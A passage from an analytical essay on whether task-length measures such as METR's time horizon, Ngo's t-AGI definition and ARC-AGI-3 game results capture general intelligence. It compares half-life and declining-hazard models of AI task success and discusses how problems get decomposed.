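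Cost is a weaker objection. Astra's run at 99.9 percent cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, reports that even systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by more than a factor of a thousand. Astra doesn't seem to search blindly through an enormous number of rules, as a high cost might suggest. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer moves than the typical human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. With either harness, its runs at maximum effort were also cheaper than those at low effort, apparently because thinking before acting saved more than it cost. Astra could still be searching at length in its private reasoning, but it isn't finding the rules by trying every move.

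ARC Prize found that once the best models understood how a game worked, they played about as efficiently as people. It had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they eventually won. Similarly, Ahn and colleagues found that people had almost all their difficulty with ARC puzzles before they began to draw their answers.

A right answer can also come from the wrong rule. In the puzzle with the bars, suppose the longer bar is also the higher one in every grid. A solver who thinks that the higher bar changes colour will still draw the right answer. Grid puzzles are scored only on the final drawing, so some of the 95.8 percent may come from rules that the puzzle designers never intended. This is less likely in the games, where a player with the wrong rule soon makes a move that doesn't do what they expected. A rule that kept making correct predictions over many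 moves and levels would be a fairly good account of the game, even if it was wrong.

### Who found the steps?

Astra's notes are the most direct evidence that a model can break a puzzle into steps on its own. In one game, the player lengthens and shortens mechanisms. Astra recorded each mechanism's length in a shorthand it made up, then planned to extend one, retract another, and then shorten the first again. Nobody had told it that the lengths mattered or that the changes had to come in that order.

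In a separate setup, Astra could write and run code. For a game set in a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find a route, then others to handle the combat rules, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. This is a sensible way to split the problem, and it includes a way to recombine the parts. Smaller models can work this way too. ARC Prize gave its first 2026 milestone prize to an entry in which a small open model treats each game as a programming problem, running code and checking the result before it continues.

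ARC Prize chose the examples from Astra because they were striking, so they don't show how often the model works like this. A model's notes may also leave out much of what determined its choices. But with the Standard harness, Astra had to rely on its notes to continue, so notes that guided its later moves are better evidence of how it worked than an explanation written afterwards.

*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent powered by GPT-5.6 completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games. The smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Like the adults with low fluid intelligence who saw Duncan's problems already split, the weaker solver did very well once someone else had worked out how to approach the problems. However, this is a company's own account of its product, and a manual could give away a level's solution as well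 as a way to think about it. Gemini could use what GPT-5.6 had found, but its score doesn't show that it could have found the same things itself.

People also did some of the decomposition for Astra. They designed each game with consistent rules and clear moves, and presented every frame as exact text. Players could safely assume that a compact explanation existed and that the same action in the same situation would always have the same effect. The best models seem to have done most of the rest themselves, working out which features mattered, what the rules were and in what order to act. Training probably gave them many of the ideas they tried, as education and puzzles do for people, but they could not have learned from it which ones a new game would need.

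ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence, and points out that the games have closed-ended goals and fully predictable mechanics. But a scientist with a strange result doesn't know whether it has a simple explanation, and may need months to find out whether they have divided the problem usefully.

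## What can measuring AI by the length of tasks say about general intelligence?

Puzzles and games are too short to show how a system would handle months of research, so some researchers ask how long a task can get before an AI system falls behind people. In 2023, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, used this idea to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. He calls a system a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each one. The system itself has no time limit.

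A one-second AGI has to beat experts at recognising objects, answering trivia questions and telling whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI has to beat them at exams, diagnosing patients and learning the rules of new games. A one-month AGI has to beat them at tasks that include founding a startup and making scientific discoveries, and a one-year AGI beats them at basically everything. Ngo thought that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and nearly one-minute AGIs.

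The bottom of this scale covers much the same tasks as Ng's one-second rule. But Ngo doesn't assume that longer tasks can be broken into one-second ones. If they always could, every one-second AGI would also be a one-year AGI, and the levels in between would be pointless. He includes those levels because he thinks staying coherent over a long time is hard. People struggle with it too, and the longer a language model works, the further it gets from the situations in its training.

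Ngo does, however, rely on decomposition for the longest tasks. Some projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, take people much longer than a year, and he claims that these can "almost always be decomposed into subtasks that don't require full global context".

### Objections from mathematics and engineering

Fermat's Last Theorem is an awkward example, because for about 350 years nobody knew what the right subtasks were. Fermat stated the theorem around 1637. In the 1950s, Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura proposed a link between elliptic curves and modular forms, two kinds of mathematical object with no known connection to Fermat's theorem. In 1986, Ken Ribet built on an idea of Gerhard Frey's to prove that the theorem would follow from their conjecture. Andrew Wiles then spent about seven years proving enough of the conjecture. A manager dividing up the problem in 1900 could not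 have assigned anyone to prove this conjecture, because nobody had proposed it yet.

Ngo could reply that finding Ribet's link was also a subtask, which an expert might manage within a year. His claim would then hold, but only because a year is long enough to learn a field and look for connections in it. The reply gives no reason to think that the subtasks could be as short as a second.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in the comments on Ngo's post. He had once helped design an unusual kind of lidar, a device that measures distances with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over it, he had built up many concepts that applied only to that device. If someone suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately list the good and bad consequences and start thinking of ways around the bad ones, even if the question had never come up before.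 He could answer that quickly only because he had already spent so long building the concepts.

Ngo replied that a month of original research on lidar is a one-month task, so his framework already predicts that it requires a one-month AGI. He thought it unfair to test an AI system on the exact questions that one expert has been studying, when the system probably knows plenty about lidar that the expert doesn't. Ngo defends his definition well, but in doing so he concedes that one-second performance in a new field can depend on a much longer period of learning.

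Byrnes also argued that tasks that take a person a month are not all equally hard for AI. Summarising a 10,000-page book might take a person a month, and he expected language models to manage that soon. He thought they would never manage a month of original lidar research without new algorithms, because the researcher has to build new concepts on top of other new concepts. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all month-long tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise think. He also thought summarising the book was harder than it looked, since a really good summary would draw on a similar web of concepts.

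Another commenter pointed out that some learning takes longer than a year, such as becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch. A system that could do every existing profession but couldn't learn a new one would still leave work for people. Breaking such learning into short subtasks helps little, because the fifth year of a surgeon's training is useful only to someone who has completed the first four.

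### Does skill at short tasks carry over to long ones?

In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, asked Ngo how long it would be before AI systems could pursue goals coherently over several days. Ngo guessed, very roughly, that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half. If *t* starts at one second and a day is counted as about 10,000 seconds, this gives six or seven years.

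Kokotajlo expected the growth to speed up. He thought a system that was very good at all 2,000-second tasks (about half an hour) would need only a bit more training to manage much longer ones. It would also automate a large part of AI research, which would bring the next gains sooner. His median guess was that AI would reach 2,000 seconds in 2026 and 10,000 seconds less than a year later.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI progress quantifies the issue in the first of these arguments with the *effective horizon length*. This is how much experience a system needs, on average, before training can show whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback on every word, while a system that learns to run a company might have to wait months. In Cotra's model, the computation needed for training grows in proportion to this length, so, other things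 being equal, a horizon of one day takes 86,400 times as much computation as a horizon of one second.

Kokotajlo traced his disagreement with Cotra and several others to this point. He thought they expected training a transformative system to take about 10³⁶ operations, because it would need a lot of practice on long tasks. He estimated about 10²⁹, because he expected developers to train mostly on short tasks and add a little practice on long ones at the end. The first figure is ten million times the second, which is about the ratio of four months to one second.

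Eric Drexler went further in a 2019 report and described how AI could be generally capable without any single system being general. He pictured a growing collection of AI services, each of which does a limited task such as translating a text or designing a circuit. When people need a new service, services that specialise in development build it.

This is the purest form of the task view of intelligence, and it allows for learning because the collection of services as a whole can acquire new skills. But some service has to work out which other services an unfamiliar problem requires, and that is the same difficulty a person faces with a new matrix problem.

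### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and defines a system's time horizon as the task length at which the system is expected to succeed at a given rate. METR usually reports the horizon for a 50 percent success rate.

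*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR measures AI systems by the length of tasks they can complete. METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores the results. Software engineers attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For the 29 percent of tasks without valid times, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the system's success rate against the logarithm of human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

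By this measure, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 49 minutes in late 2025. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that systems such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

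Ngo's tenfold gain every 18 months is a doubling every 5.4 months. That is faster than METR's original trend, which doubled every seven months, but slower than its recent one. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024. Going from GPT-4's 4 minutes to a 40-hour week in three and a half years is a 600-fold gain, while Ngo's rate would give about 215-fold. So Ngo's guess was surprisingly good, and Kokotajlo was right that growth would speed up.

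Ngo's and METR's figures differ much more in level than in growth rate. At Ngo's rate, a one-second AGI in 2023 would be a four-minute AGI now. METR's figure is about a week because it counts tasks, mostly in software, that a system completes half the time, whereas Ngo requires a system to beat most experts on most cognitive tasks. METR's tasks have also changed over the years, so even the comparison of rates is rough.

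### What a time horizon leaves out

The horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in a real kitchen. But Epoch AI, a research institute, points out that AI systems quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

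Even in software, difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rose steadily with time outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If a longer task were just more short steps of the same kind, it would be hard to explain why difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes.

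Transformer's *Against the METR graph* counts 170 tasks in METR's original suite: 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, 97 tasks of about a minute to 30 hours, and seven AI research problems of at least eight hours. The short tasks are separate problems, not steps of the long ones, so a system's scores can't show whether it fails a long task because it can't do one of the steps or because it can't work out what the steps are.

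The November update included tasks in which finding the steps is a large part of the work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Skill at short tasks may therefore have carried over to long ones, as Kokotajlo predicted, while skill at tasks a program can check may have carried over much less well to tasks that need judgment.

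Horizons are also shorter on real work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's figures for its internal research tasks. Its agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of at most a few hours, rather than a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from this kind of data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. However, OpenAI warns that its staff may give the agents different tasks as the agents improve. If those tasks have become harder, the figures understate the progress.

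### The half-life model

If a system can do an eight-hour task, why can't it do a sixteen-hour task by doing eight hours of work twice? The philosopher Toby Ord offers an answer that treats a task as a chain of short ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that every minute of a task, counted in human time, carries the same small risk of a fatal mistake. A system with a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work then has a 25 percent chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. If *h* is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

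2^(−*t*/*h*)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with *h* as the half-life. On this model, a task has the same chance of success whether we treat it as one hour of work or as sixty one-minute subtasks.

The model also predicts that a system's 80 percent horizon is just under a third of its 50 percent horizon, because the formula gives a success rate of 80 percent when *t* is 0.322 times *h*. The table compares this prediction with METR's measurements on its original suite. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, and those for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

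| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |

All four models do worse than predicted, and Opus 4.5 falls short by a factor of more than three. Some of this may be noise, since METR's 95 percent interval for the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But even at the bottom of that range, the predicted 80 percent horizon would be 35 minutes. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that had lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, which is also too little to explain the shortfall.

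The curve itself may account for more. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR notes that a model's 80 percent horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails, because this flattens the whole curve. On the newer suite, METR's 80 percent horizon for what seems to be the same model is 42 minutes.

### Falling risks or different tasks?

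Perhaps the risk of failure is highest at the beginning of a task. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a formula that lets the risk change as the task goes on:

exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*)

Here *s* sets the overall level of risk and *κ* sets how the risk changes as the task goes on. If *κ* is 1, the risk is constant, as in Ord's model. If *κ* is below 1, the risk falls. Hamilton found values of *κ* below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people.

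Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption that the risk of failure is constant. With a *κ* of 0.6, the 80 percent horizon should be 0.15 times the 50 percent horizon, or 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. An 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes would require a *κ* of about 0.48. But Hamilton's estimate of *κ* for Opus 4.5 was close to those for other models, which puzzled Ord.

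A falling risk of failure may mean that a solver who is still on track after the first hour has probably understood the problem and only has to carry out the solution.

However, the same curve can appear without any change in risk, as Ord noted in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard for some AI system, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The risk is constant within every task. Across all tasks, the system has a 50 percent horizon of about three hours. Ord's rule then predicts an 80 percent horizon of 58 minutes, but the true figure is 40 minutes, because the hard tasks produce many failures even when they are short. Among long tasks, nearly all the successes come from the easy kind, so the success rate falls slowly and the risk seems to decline.

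OpenAI's internal figures show the same slow decline. The agents succeeded on 46 percent of tasks that took about three hours. A constant risk of failure would imply 21 percent on six-hour tasks, but the agents succeeded on 35 percent of tasks that took four to eight hours. They also succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run models. Such large differences between kinds of task could explain the slow decline by themselves.

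In METR's data, tasks of equal length also vary widely in difficulty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimates each task's difficulty separately from its length. It puts the 80 percent horizon of what seems to be Opus 4.5 at about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty, but at about five minutes for a task picked at random, because the hardest tasks lower the success rate. METR's own figure is 42 minutes. Statisticians who work with METR agreed that the horizon for a random task is the right one to use, but thought Moss's figure was too low. One of them suspected that errors in the human completion times made tasks of equal length seem to vary more in difficulty than they do. He recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both estimated and measured times, only about 60 percent of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured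 time.

### What repeated attempts show

One can separate the two explanations by giving a system the same task repeatedly and checking whether it succeeds consistently. Repeated attempts provide information that a curve of METR's type lacks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no such curve, however precisely measured, can rule out a risk that rises during each task.

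Suppose each task has its own constant risk of failure *λ* per minute, and attempts are independent. An attempt at a task of length *t* then succeeds with probability e^(−*λt*). The probability that two attempts both succeed is e^(−*λt*) × e^(−*λt*) = e^(−2*λt*), which is the probability of succeeding once at a task twice as long. This holds for every *λ*, so it also holds on average across easy and hard tasks, provided long tasks have the same mix of risks per minute as short ones. The length at which two attempts both succeed half the time should therefore be half the ordinary horizon, and for four attempts it should be a quarter. If the risk falls during a task, these horizons should be shorter still.

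Horizons for repeated success turn out to be longer than a constant risk of failure would predict. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon for four successes was, on average, only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one, instead of the predicted four times. Zhao's own analysis of five leading models on the original suite also counts against a constant or falling risk, although the result on the newer suite depends on how METR obtained the human times. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 percent of the sets of attempts at a task, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts had been independent.

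So an AI system mostly either can do a task or can't. We wouldn't expect this if failures were slips scattered evenly along a chain of short steps. Voting, which corrected MAKER's slips, doesn't help with a task that a model fails every time. Such a task may contain one step that the model never finds, and dividing the other steps into smaller pieces won't help the model find it. Alternatively, the model might lack a piece of knowledge, or the task might be broken. Attempts that run at the same time can also fail together because of a technical fault, though Zhao tried to avoid this by comparing attempts from different batches.

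Zhao's results could also mean that the risk really rises as a task goes on. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed. Earlier mistakes still made later ones more likely in models that didn't reason at length first. When Qwen3 did reason at length first, it stayed fairly steady over 100 turns. Zhao calls for experiments that test the same task at several lengths to find out which explanation is right.

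### Does a collection of tasks amount to general intelligence?

A time horizon sums up a system in one number, as an IQ score does for a person. This is reasonable if scores on different tasks rise and fall together. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on that correlation to combine many benchmarks into a single score. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the index uses statistics similar to theirs but doesn't tie the result to how long tasks take people, so it can cover more kinds of task but is harder to interpret.

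But a common factor in AI scores may arise simply because newer models tend to be larger and to have more training, which improves nearly everything at once. Suppose that a model's release date accounts for 80 percent of the variation in its scores on each of two benchmarks, and that the remaining variation on one is unrelated to the remaining variation on the other. The scores will correlate at 0.8, even though among models released at the same time, a model's score on one benchmark doesn't help predict its score on the other. Similarly, in a group of children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet have bigger vocabularies because they tend to be older. Thomson's sampling theory offers another explanation of how a common factor can arise without a common ability.

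A model with a high overall score can also have important gaps. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a profile instead of a single number. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Researchers would test an AI system on unpublished tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks to a representative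 sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The profile would show the percentage of these adults the system outperforms on each faculty.

This keeps an average from hiding one weakness. A system at the 99th percentile in nine faculties and the 5th percentile in learning would average about 90, but it might be nearly useless in an unfamiliar job. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties would fail at some things most people can do. For example, they expect that a system that can't plan would struggle with long tasks, but they say researchers still need to demonstrate such links. They also find large gaps in existing tests, including those for learning and metacognition.

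High scores on all the basic faculties would not show that a system can work out for itself how to break a problem into parts. Burnell and colleagues want each test to isolate one faculty, so that researchers can tell where a weakness lies. But a problem that requires only one faculty is already partly broken down for the solver, much as Duncan's separated grids were for people with low fluid intelligence. Tests of problem solving would have to measure whether a system can work out what an unfamiliar problem requires, without telling it beforehand.

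### What a defender of the task view would have to add

Ngo's definition allows for learning and working out how to divide a problem, since an expert who has a month will do a lot of both. But measuring a system on tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring does not by itself justify conclusions about all tasks of the same length. To justify them, a defender of the task view would need to count dividing a problem as a task itself.

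A test could give a system a hard problem and ask only for a plan. Weaker solvers who had failed the problem on their own would then try to follow the plan, each seeing only their own part. If they succeeded, the system must have supplied what they lacked. METR's request for new test designs comes close to this, but its staff judged the plans and nobody carried them out.

The length of such tasks would be hard to measure. METR averages only the successful human attempts, because people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task. This works reasonably well when almost any engineer would eventually succeed. But if one expert in ten works out how to divide a problem within an hour and the other nine never do, METR would record the problem as a one-hour task. A defender would have to report how many people succeed as well as how long they take.

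The test would also have to include choosing the problem. Byrnes pointed out that scientists decide for themselves which questions are promising. According to iXBT, OpenAI's specialists attribute the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra mostly to people. But some who worked on the early stage of training said they had developed certain solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them thought he was still better at telling which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

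To test learning, a defender needs to measure how much performance changes. Researchers could give an AI system and a human expert a month with a device as unfamiliar as Byrnes's lidar, and ask both quick questions about it before and after. They would compare the gains rather than the final scores, which is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only in training or from the text they are given, and that a robust system should also retain what it learns over time.

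The same experiment could show how far a month of learning can be divided. At the end, the system would write notes on what it had learned, and a fresh copy would use them to answer the questions. If the copy did as well as the original, one worker could hand the work to another at any point. If it did much worse, part of the skill would have stayed with the original and could not be included in a list of tasks.
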